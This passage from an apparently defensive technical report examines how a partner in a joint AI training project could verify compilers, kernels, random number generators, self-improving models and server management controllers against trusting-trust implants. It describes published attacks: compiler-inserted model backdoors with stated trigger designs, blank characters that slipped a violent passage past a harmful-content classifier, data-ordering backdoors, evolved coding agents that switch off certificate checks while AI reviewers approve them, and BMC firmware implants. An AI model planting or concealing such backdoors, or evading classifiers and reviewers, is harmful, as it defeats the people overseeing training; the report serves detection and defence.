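C would begin with the ordinary compiler, GCC or Clang (the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler). Each can compile the other, so either can serve as the second compiler. But Clang's developers used GCC to build its early versions, so the two are less independent than they look. A GCC from the Guix bootstrap would be a useful third check.

Most of the remaining software is simpler, because Python, PyTorch and the machine learning compilers do not have to compile themselves. Once C has a GCC or Clang that it trusts, it can use it to rebuild these programs and compare the results with what A supplied. For NVIDIA hardware the work would divide roughly as follows:

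| Part | Source public? | What C can do |
|---|---|---|
| GCC or LLVM | Yes | Diverse double-compiling |
| Python | Yes | Rebuild and compare |
| PyTorch, Triton, XLA | Yes | Rebuild and compare, except for code that passes through NVIDIA's closed tools |
| NVIDIA's assembler | No | Nothing from source |
| Driver, the part inside the Linux kernel | Yes, for current accelerators | Rebuild and compare |
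| Driver, the libraries outside the kernel | No | Nothing from source |

Triton and XLA are open-source machine learning compilers. For NVIDIA accelerators, both normally translate a model's operations into PTX, a readable intermediate language. Either NVIDIA's assembler, `ptxas`, or the closed part of its driver then turns the PTX into the instructions that the chip runs. C can therefore check the software that writes the PTX but not the program that translates it. Wheeler's GCC test also left out the assembler, but he could have included it, because the source of GCC's usual assembler is public.

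C cannot easily get around this by reading the machine code. That requires a disassembler, a program that turns machine code into readable text, and NVIDIA supplies the standard one for its chips. Wheeler notes in his dissertation that Thompson also corrupted the disassembler in his demonstration, so that it concealed the change.

A could close the gap by giving C the source of `ptxas` and the driver libraries, along with complete build instructions. If A wanted to keep these secret, a third party that both members trust could read the source on C's behalf, rebuild the executables, and publish only the hashes of the source and the matching executables. Matching a rebuilt executable to the supplied one can be difficult even when the supplier cooperates, as Britain found with Huawei's equipment. If A refuses both options, C cannot confirm from source what any kernel does after A's assembler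 has processed it.

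## Testing machine learning compilers and closed kernel libraries

If A refuses to release the source of its assembler and libraries, C can still test them by giving a kernel known inputs, checking the outputs, and searching the executable for code that should not be there. Such tests are good at finding frequent errors but poor at finding an implant with a rare trigger.

### What these tools change, and which are closed

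A machine learning compiler rarely runs a model's operations exactly as the researcher wrote them. It fuses neighbouring operations into one kernel, so that the chip does not have to write intermediate results to memory and read them back. It also reorders calculations so that more of them can run at once. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example in which the open-source compiler TVM merged two operations:

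$$\frac{(0.1x+0.3)-0.1}{\sqrt{1.0}} \;\rightarrow\; 0.1x+0.2$$

The two sides are algebraically equal but can round differently, so C can't require a compiled model to give exactly the same numbers as the original.

The compiler or library also chooses a kernel for each operation. A library may have many kernels for matrix multiplication, each suited to certain sizes and number formats, and some tools time several candidates and keep the fastest. A test on small matrices may run different code from the training run, so C should test the sizes and formats that the run will use.

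Most widely used machine learning compilers are open source, including PyTorch's own compiler, XLA, TVM and Microsoft's ONNX Runtime. The closed parts are mostly closer to the chip. NVIDIA supplies cuBLAS, its matrix multiplication library, and the core of cuDNN only in compiled form. The core of TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for trained models, is also closed. Google supplies the part of XLA that generates code for its TPU accelerators as a compiled binary. AMD, by contrast, publishes the source of its main kernel libraries.

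### When the compiler is malicious

In ImpNet, Clifford and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the compiler. They altered TVM so that each model it compiled contained a trigger detector and a switch that replaced the model's answer when the detector found the trigger. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short Light Blue Touchpaper post about the work, compares the attack with Thompson's. His compiler recognised the `login` program, while the altered TVM has to recognise what sort of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model.

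The text trigger is a pattern of gaps between repetitions of the same word. One version uses seven occurrences of "and", each at most nine words after the previous one, which allows $9^7$ or about 4.8 million patterns (22 bits). A search of Wikipedia did not find the chosen pattern. Another version uses blank characters that look like spaces in many typefaces. A classifier for harmful content flagged a violent passage but passed it after these characters were inserted. The image trigger has 300 bits and changes the colours in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels by the smallest possible step.

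The backdoor worked every time in their tests and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so checking accuracy would not reveal it. Metamorphic testing, which alters a model in ways that should not affect its answers and checks that they stay the same, would also miss it, because the backdoor is present in every version.

Clifford and colleagues suggest running the model twice, once with a little random noise in the input. The noise would destroy the trigger, so two very different answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation needed to use the model, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

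C has a simpler remedy in a joint project. ImpNet's backdoor is in the compiled program and doesn't change the weights, so a member can avoid the backdoor by taking the weights home and compiling them with a clean compiler.

### When the model is malicious

That remedy fails against the attack that Chen and colleagues studied, because the compiler is uncompromised and the attacker supplies the model. They first measured how much compilation changes ordinary models by running 100 inputs through them before and after compilation. The outputs differed by between about $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-6}$, which never changed a model's answer.

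The attacker prepares a model with a hidden switch that a difference of this size can turn on when the input contains the trigger. Before compilation, the switch stays off, so the trigger has no effect. In the compiled model, the compiler's ordinary rounding turns the switch on.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's, TVM and ONNX Runtime) and two hardware platforms, an Intel processor and an NVIDIA graphics chip. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer no more often than guessing would. After compilation, it succeeded in all 36 combinations of model, compiler and hardware. The abstract reports a 100% success rate, but the detailed results range from 96.6% to 100%, and all the figures below 99.8% come from one model. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time.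 The attack also succeeded 99% of the time on language classifiers.

Four published backdoor detectors, applied before compilation, scored the prepared models much like clean ones because the backdoor was not yet active. They gave clearly worse scores to models with a conventional backdoor, so the detectors were working.

In one variant of the attack, Chen and colleagues tuned a model for PyTorch's compiler on the graphics chip. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time with that combination, but only 10.8% of the time, about the rate of guessing, with the other five combinations of compiler and hardware. This variant should worry C in particular, because C's test may miss the attack if A later runs the model with a different compiler.

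More training weakened the backdoor without removing it. In three models, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to between 5% and 24%, still above the rate for clean models. C therefore has reason to be careful with trained weights that another member supplies. If the members generate the random starting weights together, nobody can insert a prepared model at the beginning, though someone could still substitute one at the end.

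Chen and colleagues also looked for the same weakness in models nobody had tampered with. They searched the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, for inputs on which compilation changed the answer, and found what they call natural triggers in 31 of them. Two details make this result less alarming. The search looked for inputs on which the model was almost exactly undecided between two answers, where a tiny difference can tip the result, and the triggers were fairly large. The triggers do show that a compiled model that matches the original on ordinary test inputs may not match it on every input.

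### From compiled models to training

Both experiments concern trained models in use. Clifford and colleagues left compilation for training out of their map of the places where an attacker could insert a backdoor, though they note that it has its own weak points. In training, the compiler also produces the code that computes each correction to the weights. An implant there would have access to the model's structure and could add errors to those corrections. Recompiling the finished model would not remove their effect on the weights.

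Researchers have tested tampering during training in the framework, a neighbouring part of the software. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes a 2024 attack on dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any of them. The attack altered the framework's dropout code so that the choice was no longer random, which changed the model's accuracy on particular classes. It did not change the data or the researcher's own program.

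### Tampering with data order and random numbers

A training library can also influence a model through the order of its training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed this without changing a single example. Suppose that training goes through $N$ batches. Let $L_j$ be the model's error on batch $j$, $\nabla L_j$ the direction in which that error rises fastest, and $\nabla^2 L_j$ the rate at which this direction changes as the weights change. With a small step size $\eta$, the final weights are approximately

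$$w_{N+1} \approx w_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(w_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(w_1)\,\nabla L_k(w_1)$$

The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in. The double sum pairs each batch only with the batches before it, so whoever sets the order can change that sum's value.

In one experiment, moving individual examples between batches cut an image classifier's accuracy from 91% to 31% or less. Reordering whole batches did less damage and made almost no difference to a news article classifier. When the attack affected only the tenth pass through the data, accuracy was still 3 percentage points lower at the hundredth.

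Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor by choosing genuine examples whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of doctored ones. When the attacker had access to the model, the trigger worked at best 91% of the time, compared with over 99% for doctored data. Without access, the best figure was 68%. Those figures are for a pattern that spans the whole image. A trigger of nine white lines across the top worked 34% of the time with access and 18% without, where guessing would give 10%.

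These were small models that saw the same data many times, and the attacker used the first pass to learn what the data contained. Large language models usually see most of their data only once, which would make the attack harder for an outsider. But Member A may know the dataset in advance and has many places to put the code. Shumailov and colleagues list the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, and the software that picks random samples or loads data early.

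The order normally comes from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure that turns a starting number called a seed into a long sequence that looks random. Other such sequences set the initial weights and determine what dropout switches off. Anyone who knows the seed can reproduce the sequence. Prabhu and colleagues found that frameworks differ widely in how they set the seed. JAX requires the user to supply one, while Keras by default uses a fixed piece of text.

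Statistical tests give C limited protection here. Prabhu and colleagues know of no framework among those they studied that runs a full set of such tests on its random number generators, and a malicious generator can pass them anyway. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) hid an attack in a generator, and the tests suggested by NIST did not detect it. The attack corrupted a procedure that certifies how much change to its input a model can withstand, making the certified figure wrong by a factor of up to 81. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes how to plant a backdoor in a simple kind of model built on randomly drawn features, which an inspector cannot detect even with access to the whole model. The method works with any procedure for training the weights on top of those features, so checking the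 training procedure would not help.

Prabhu and colleagues built a tool, RNGGuard, that replaces insecure calls to a random number generator or tests the numbers as the program runs. It caught an attack that drew the initial weights from the wrong distribution. On a small image model, replacement raised the time for one pass through the data from 15 to 22 seconds, and testing raised it to 132. Loading and shuffling data took most of the time on that model, so the slowdown for a large language model could be very different.

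C can do better than statistical testing because a generator's output is predictable once the seed is known. Each member could commit to a secret number before the run, then reveal it to the others, and they could combine the numbers into a seed that none of them chose. C can then recompute the sequence on its own computers. PyTorch's generator for accelerators, Philox, works with whole numbers, so its raw output should match exactly. C must also record which examples were in each batch, since a library could generate the right numbers and then ignore them.

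### An accidental fault in a compiler

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an idea of how long a compiler fault can last when nobody is trying to hide it. Anthropic runs some Claude models on Google's TPUs. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. The XLA compiler had moved some calculations from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers for speed, so two parts of the program could identify different words as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

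In late August 2025 Anthropic fixed what it believed was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a different fault in the compiler, which the workaround had been hiding, possibly for eight months. A fast, approximate routine for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic reversed the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, after the fault had affected users for about ten days, and for Opus 3 on 12 September, after about two and a half weeks.

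This bug was harder to isolate because two unrelated bugs were degrading Claude's answers at the same time. The company's evaluations also missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A training run has no users to report problems, and if the resulting model were slightly worse, there would be many innocent explanations.

The fault also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were on. It sometimes escaped inspection by accident, much as Thompson's code was designed to escape one kind of inspection. C should therefore test kernels in the same environment as the real run, with the same batch sizes and without extra debugging tools.

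### Comparing, reading and replacing kernels

The code that triggered Anthropic's fault gave correct results on ordinary processors. This suggests the most basic test of a closed kernel, in which C writes a plain version of the operation in 64-bit arithmetic, runs it on its own processors, and compares the results with the kernel's. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about a trillion operations, which a server can do in seconds, so C can check thousands of these products.

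The difficulty is choosing the tolerance. Suppose that a kernel multiplies numbers in bfloat16 and keeps its totals in the 32-bit format. Each product fits exactly, so only the additions round. If the chip rounds each addition to the nearest number, the error in a sum of $n$ products is at most about

$$|\text{error}| \le n\,2^{-24}\sum_i |a_i b_i|$$

When $n = 8{,}192$, the limit is one part in 2,048 of the sum on the right. In practice most rounding errors cancel, so the typical error is closer to $\sqrt{n}\,2^{-24}$, or one part in 185,000. If C sets its tolerance at the guaranteed limit, an implant can cause errors about 90 times the typical size and still pass. C can narrow this gap by averaging the errors over many outputs, because ordinary rounding errors should mostly average out and a consistent bias would not. But the attack by Chen and colleagues needed only differences of a millionth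 or less, which no workable tolerance would exclude.

Differential testing runs the same operation through two independently written libraries and compares their answers. Both can run on the accelerator, so C can try far more inputs than with a slow reference. Chen and colleagues list many tools for testing machine learning compilers this way, but the tools mainly look for accidental bugs, such as invalid memory access or a wrong simplification. The comparison can also miss faults in anything the two libraries share. On an NVIDIA chip, an open kernel written in Triton and a closed one from cuBLAS may both have passed through NVIDIA's assembler, and both use the same driver and circuits.

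C can also read the machine code. Clifford and colleagues did this with Ghidra, a free disassembler and analysis tool, on a language model that contained ImpNet. The program ran to several tens of thousands of lines, and its overall structure looked the same as in a clean version. One function of about 12,000 lines had about 600 extra lines and called three additional functions. The names of those three hinted at their purpose, but an attacker who supplied a precompiled model could remove the names, and 114 functions in the same file already had none. The researchers consider detection feasible for someone who already knows the attack but intractable in general. They also had good independent tools for the processor they inspected, whereas on NVIDIA's accelerators C would depend on A's disassembler.

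Replacing the closed kernels with open ones avoids much of this work, since C can read the source and rebuild it. Clifford and colleagues urge users of safety-critical models to reject closed compilers they cannot verify, and accept that this may reduce efficiency. If closed kernels take up a share $p$ of the running time and the open versions take $s$ times as long, the whole run takes $1 + p(s-1)$ times as long. With $p = 0.8$ and open kernels that are 10% slower, a 90-day run would take about a week longer. These numbers are illustrative, and C would need to measure its own. The slowdown can also shrink over time. Anthropic had been using the faulty approximate routine for speed, but found only a minor loss of efficiency when it switched to an exact one.

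Open kernels would still have to go through A's assembler. C could also keep the fast closed kernels for the run and recheck a sample of its steps with the open ones.

### The limit of random testing

All the tests that compare outputs share a weakness, which is that C has to choose the inputs. Suppose that an implant activates when four bfloat16 numbers at a fixed place in a matrix have particular values. That is a 64-bit trigger. If C tries $N$ random inputs, the chance that at least one of them sets it off is

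$$1-(1-2^{-64})^N \approx \frac{N}{2^{64}}$$

For a trillion inputs, this is about 5 in 100 million. C would need around $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ inputs for an even chance, which would take 400 years at a billion a second. If the implant looked for the four numbers anywhere in a large matrix, each input would test many sets of four at once and C's chances would be much better, but the attacker could make the trigger as hard to find as before by using eight numbers. Faster computers help C very little, since each bit the attacker adds to the trigger doubles the work.

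Random testing is much more useful against an implant that activates often, such as one meant to degrade the model through frequent small errors. If a kernel gives a detectably wrong answer on one random input in a million, three million tests have a 95% chance of finding it. After a trillion clean tests, C could be 95% confident that fewer than about three random inputs in a trillion produce such an error. But this limit may not apply to a training run, where the numbers come from real text and partly trained weights.

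C can avoid guessing the trigger by saving inputs from the run and repeating those steps with a reference or an open kernel. If the trigger occurred in one of the repeated steps, the test includes it, however many bits long it is. (For matrix products, a check with random vectors takes much less computation than a full repeat.) The number of steps C must repeat depends on how often the implant acted. If it acted in $m$ steps and C rechecks a random share $q$ of all steps, C will recheck at least one of those $m$ steps with probability $1-(1-q)^m$. Checking 1% of steps therefore has a 95% chance of catching an implant that acts in 300 steps. In the data-ordering experiments, however, most of the small models had learned the backdoor after three to five bad batches. A large model would probably need more, but if five were enough, checking 1% of steps would catch the implant only about one time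 in twenty, and C would have to repeat 45% of the run to reach 95%.

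## Finding where an implant could copy itself into the next generation

C can replace a tampered kernel with a clean one, but an implant that copies itself into every new version would survive a replacement built with the same tools. C's inspectors therefore need to find each point at which one generation of a product helps to make the next. Thompson's compiler could pass on its implant because it met three conditions:

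1. The implant recognised its own next version.
2. It reinserted itself into that version.
3. It was in an executable, which hardly anyone reads.

AI development has at least three loops where an implant might copy itself into the next generation. Ordinary compilers build later compilers, chips run the software used to design later chips, and trained models write kernels, compilers and training code for their successors.

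### Compilers and the tools around them

Ordinary compilers can meet all three conditions, but the recognition is fragile. Thompson's code searched for a pattern in the compiler's source, so a programmer who happened to rewrite that passage would have stopped the implant from spreading without knowing it was there.

Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, avoided this weakness by using a different tool, `strip`, a standard utility that removes symbol names and other unneeded information from finished executables and never handles source code. NixOS, a Linux distribution, builds itself from about twenty ready-made programs, including `strip`, and an older copy of `strip` processes each new one. The researchers tampered with only the first copy. Whenever the altered program ran under the name `strip`,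 the implant added itself to every suitable executable the program processed. It therefore reached each new copy of `strip` without having to recognise it, and passed through every stage of the build.

They then built a complete graphical installer from unmodified source. The implant reached 3,790 of the 3,791 programs that a user can run from the command line. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip `strip`. Every package built successfully, and the installer passed its functional tests. The implant also reached programs written in Rust and Go, whereas a compiler implant reaches only programs in the languages that the compiler translates.

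Diverse double-compiling would miss the implant if both builds used the tampered `strip`, because both outputs would contain the same change. C could catch it by getting `strip` from an independent source for one build, or by starting from a tiny seed as Guix does. Malka and colleagues also checked close to forty utilities that NixOS uses in its builds. They found that `patchelf`, which adjusts finished executables, could pass on an implant in the same way, and that two file-copying tools might. The same attack might not work on the distribution that A supplies, because other distributions have different build procedures, but C's rebuild should still cover every tool that handles a finished executable.

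### From chips to the next chips

Chip designers describe circuits in a language such as Verilog, and design software turns the description into a layout. An implant in that software could add a hardware trojan to each design it processes, much as a compromised compiler can add a backdoor to a program. For the trojan to copy itself, the finished chip would have to tamper with the next chip's design while running the design software.

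Building a chip trojan that copies itself into the next generation of chips is much harder than what Thompson did with a compiler. Designers fix a chip's circuits before the next design exists, so the trojan would have to recognise an unfamiliar design and insert a working copy of itself. The change would then have to get past the designer's own checks. Nobody appears to have documented such a trojan or built one as an experiment.

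AI could supply some of the missing knowledge, and Google already uses it in chip design. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip produces chip layouts in hours, where people needed weeks or months. A later system, the coding agent AlphaEvolve, uses Gemini models to propose programs and automated evaluators to score them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), it proposed a Verilog rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for optimising the next generation of TPUs.

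A model can recognise a chip design from the meaning of its code, without searching for a fixed pattern. But it would have to write its implant in Verilog, where people and other programs can look for it. Google required AlphaEvolve's rewrite to pass verification that the circuit still worked correctly. If that verification proved that the old and new circuits agree on every input, it would rule out a hidden trigger in the rewritten logic, but tests on sample inputs could miss one. Proofs matter more as designs get harder to follow. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean described one AlphaEvolve circuit as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the silicon, and a reviewer would struggle to judge a circuit like that by reading it.

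### From a model to its successor

AI models already help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers all of Anthropic's code, so the share for training code could be higher or lower. Counting lines also gives more weight to longer code. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic called its own figure of an eightfold rise in output "almost certainly an overstatement" for this reason.

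In a more direct example from Google, AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made an important Gemini kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so a model had improved the code that trains its own family. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5% by changing low-level GPU instructions, which engineers typically don't modify directly. Code at that level comes close to meeting Thompson's third condition, because few people would read it.

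Other groups use similar methods. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites a GPU kernel and automatically measures its correctness and speed, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes one that tests each candidate on TPU hardware. If automatic tests only compare outputs on sample inputs, a kernel that misbehaves only on a rare trigger could pass them and be chosen for its speed.

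A model could recognise training code for its successor more reliably than Thompson's compiler recognised its own source. Reinsertion would be harder, because the inserted code would have to give the next model the same hidden behaviour, including the tendency to pass it on.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this process separately. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), a model trained on tampered data reliably produced a planted cryptographic key of up to 100 characters when given a trigger. An attacker could plant malicious code in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues used a data-ordering attack to show that training software can put a backdoor into a model's weights. But no implant is publicly known to have spread from a model, through the code it wrote, into its successor's weights.

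### The closest experiment

Roesner and Kohno (2026) came closest in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, using coding agents that modify themselves. Each agent attempted a set of programming tasks, looked at its results, and rewrote parts of itself to do better. The software around the model, including its tools and standing instructions, changed from one generation to the next, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

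The researchers acted as an attacker who controls only the tasks, and designed a set that an agent could pass only by switching off the check that a web server's certificate is genuine. They then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks, three times each, where switching off the check was unnecessary and dangerous. In two of the three systems tested, SICA and Hyperagents, every solution from the affected agents switched it off. Agents that had evolved on a clean version of the tasks never did.

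The attack was less dependable than Thompson's. On the third system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, it worked only after the researchers changed an internal prompt that had discouraged task-specific improvements. Even then, it succeeded with only one of the three models they tried.

Once an agent had the flaw, it was hard to remove. The researchers let one affected agent from each system continue to evolve on clean tasks, and at least 28 of each agent's 30 solutions still had the flaw. Evolving the agents on a general security benchmark worked little better. Tasks designed to penalise the flaw helped much more, but only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction completely.

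The flaw persisted without recognising or copying itself, because each generation inherited the previous one's instructions and nothing in the new tasks gave the agent a strong reason to remove them. The instructions were in plain English, so anyone who read them could have found the problem. SICA's review committee of three language models let the flaw through. In one run the agent called the instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee asked only for simpler wording. In a separate test, the researchers added a fourth model as a security reviewer, with instructions to veto insecure changes. This reviewer approved the flaw in the first generation and rejected it in the second, after which all the test solutions were safe.

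### Readable code and unreadable weights

Thompson's implant could go from one executable to the next without ever appearing in source code. An implant that spreads through model-written code has to pass through code that people can read, which gives C a chance to stop it there. If C has checked the training code thoroughly, it matters much less which model wrote it.

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, similarly argues that a program written by a model deserves more trust than a model that transforms code directly, because engineers can inspect, verify and reuse the program. The survey also found that there were still few well-designed studies of models generating core parts of compilers.

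Checking the model itself is much harder. As the LessWrong post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* points out, someone skilled at reverse-engineering could find Thompson's implant in the machine code, but nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer a neural network. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, also considers direct inspection of a model's weights infeasible for now. He proposes asking several independently trained models for the same piece of code and choosing the version that the others find most natural. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that model $j$ gives to the code written by model $i$, that code's score is

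$$S_i = -\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_{ij}}{n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and a lower score is better. McDanel acknowledges that the method needs models of diverse origin and a malicious change that is large relative to the code. Suppose that a program has 1,000 tokens and the attacker changes one, which the other models consider 1,000 times less likely than the honest choice. Leaving aside any effect on later tokens, the score rises by only $\ln(1000)/1000$, or about 0.007, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide.

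Reading code also misses what a model passes on through data. Developers often train a new model on an older one's outputs, a method called distillation, and *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors designed to survive it. C should therefore record which training data and which code came from models.

### Whether reviewers can keep up

Readable code protects C only if somebody reads it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. It also reports that GitHub, the largest site for hosting software, went from about a billion code changes in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026. Both facts suggest that code is being written faster than people are reading it, though neither measures how much a reviewer can check properly.

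An automated Claude reviewer now examines every proposed change at Anthropic, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. This should catch many mistakes, but it protects less well against an implant in Claude, because the Claude that writes a change and the Claude that reviews it could both carry the implant. C would do better to use a reviewer from a different developer, and to reserve its human reviewers for code that directly affects the weights, such as kernels, data loaders and the routine that applies each correction.

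### An AI-written second compiler

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." An AI-written compiler fails that standard, but diverse double-compiling requires only that the second compiler translate one program accurately and not contain the same implant as the compiler under test.

Such a compiler has become cheap to write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000. It can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. The programs it produces run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, but C needs only an accurate translation.

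C could not use it directly on a current GCC. It would have to start from a version old enough to be written in C and work forwards, as the Guix bootstrap does.

The compiler may not be fully independent of GCC. Claude had no internet access during the project, but it had very probably learned from GCC's public source code during training. It couldn't have learned a trusting-trust implant from that code, because such an implant is absent from the source. Shared training data is more likely to give two compilers the same bugs than the same implant.

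The more worrying links are to GCC's executables. The agents used GCC as a reference when they debugged their compiler on the Linux kernel. Their own assembler and linker were still unreliable, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. If C did the same, an implant in that assembler could affect both sides of the comparison. The agents also wrote their compiler in Rust. Rust's main compiler compiles itself and relies on LLVM, so the agents' compiler is a poor independent check on Clang, which also relies on LLVM. C could instead ask for a compiler written in simple C and build it with the tools from a Guix bootstrap.

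C should also consider who trained the model. An unrelated implant in the second compiler would normally cause a mismatch, which C would investigate. A false match requires the second compiler to contain the same implant as A's compiler, and A is the member best placed to train a model to write that implant. C should therefore choose a model that A did not train and request the compiler only after A has delivered its own. C could also commission another compiler from a different developer's model, or use one with stronger guarantees. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (2025) suggests using its own certified compiler as the second compiler.

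## Inspecting baseboard management controllers

Even after C rebuilds the compilers and replaces the kernels, anyone who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) may be able to swap them again, so the BMC came first in C's order of inspection.

### What a BMC can reach

A BMC has its own processor, memory and operating system, and a flash chip that stores its firmware when the power is off. It starts as soon as the server has mains power, before the host runs any code, and keeps running after the host shuts down. The security researcher HD Moore notes in *Lights Out*, an August 2026 talk, that only cutting the mains power stops it.

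Some BMCs have their own network port and others share the host's. A shared port puts the controller behind network rules written for the server. On several makes, an administrator can switch between the two with a single command, so C can't rely on the network diagram.

Every BMC gives its operator a remote keyboard and screen, and most can present the host with a virtual disk to boot from. On Dell servers, the BMC also supplies programs that the host runs before any operating system loads. This feature is documented, but it means that whoever controls the BMC chooses those programs.

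Some controllers can also read and write the host's memory without the operating system detecting it. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2018), in *Subverting your server through its BMC*, took over a host this way from iLO 4, the controller in two older generations of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers. The evidence is weaker for chips from ASPEED, which supplies the BMCs in NVIDIA's racks. In the DEF CON version of his talk, Moore listed this kind of access as work in progress. One route on a newer ASPEED chip allowed writing to the host's memory but not reading it. The host's IOMMU, which limits which memory other devices can reach, can block some attempts, so C should ask A whether it is switched on.

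Nobody appears to have demonstrated an attack on a training run through a BMC, but it is easy to see how one could work. Long runs occasionally restart because hardware fails, and at a restart the BMC could boot the host from an altered disk. The altered system could then load a different kernel library or change the order of the training data.

The controller could also edit a checkpoint, the saved copy of the weights from which a run resumes. Encrypting the disk helps only if the controller can't read the key from the host's memory. C could record a hash of each checkpoint on a separate machine and compare it when the run resumes, which would reveal any change made after the hash was recorded but not one made before.

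An attacker can also get into a BMC without using the management network. On many servers, a program with full administrator rights on the host can create a BMC account or replace the BMC's firmware without a password. Parts such as network cards and power supplies share an internal bus with the BMC, and Moore found that the BMC does not authenticate them and that the code reading their replies has flaws. An attacker could therefore use a tampered power supply, which C ranked last, to get into the BMC, which C ranked first.

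### Attacks and flaws on record

The best-known BMC implant is iLOBleed, which the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz described in December 2021. It infected iLO 4 firmware and had been in use since 2020. According to Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant*, the attackers wiped a server's disks repeatedly, because reinstalling the operating system left the controller's firmware untouched. The implant also blocked firmware updates while reporting that they had succeeded. It was detectable because the infected firmware reported its version as 2.55 but showed the login page of version 2.30. SecurityWeek reported that the targets were organisations in Iran and that the attackers had not been identified.

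Like Thompson's compiler at PWB, iLOBleed had a visible mistake, in this case on the login page. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* warned that the malware's makers would probably correct it now that the report was public.

NVIDIA's security researchers examined MegaRAC, a widely used BMC firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI), and presented the results at DEF CON in August 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. One flaw let an attacker run code on the controller before logging in. From the controller, the team opened a command line on the host without a password and found the host's disk unencrypted. They also wrote directly to the flash chip that holds the host's firmware, and could switch off Secure Boot, which normally makes the host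 refuse unsigned startup code.

The NVIDIA team had no access to AMI's source code and worked from a device image. Similarly, even a cooperative Member A may be unable to give C the source code for its own servers' management firmware.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed another MegaRAC flaw, CVE-2024-54085, which let a remote attacker skip the login. That June, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, added it to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says that no BMC flaw had been on the list before. CISA named no victims or attackers, so the listing shows that somebody used the flaw but not how widely.

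An attacker with this access could change voltage settings and permanently damage a server, so a halt caused through the BMC could do more harm than the delay of an ordinary restart. The firmware is also common. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* lists NVIDIA, Lenovo and HPE among the companies with AMI controllers in their products, though Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. Each server maker had to put AMI's patch into its own update before it could reach customers.

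Supermicro's BMCs check a digital signature before they install new firmware. In January 2025, a flaw that let altered firmware pass this check became public. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware security company, bypassed the first fix and then the next one. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) concludes that the fixes released in January 2026 closed the hole. Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* reports that altered firmware ran on one board despite its root of trust, a hardware feature meant to stop unauthorised firmware at startup.

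heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reported no evidence of attacks after the second round of findings. An attacker would have needed administrator access or an administrator willing to install the file, but in a joint project administrators install whatever the maintainer sends them. C should not assume that firmware is what the signer released just because the controller accepted its signature. Ivanov also notes that Supermicro kept the same signing key, and that on one board the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system, where someone who already controls the BMC could bypass it.

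### How many controllers are exposed

Moore's survey began with 170,869 internet addresses that a search engine for connected devices had listed as possible management hardware. Of these, 126,151 answered. He identified 83,659 as BMCs and 27,796 as decoys set up to attract attackers.

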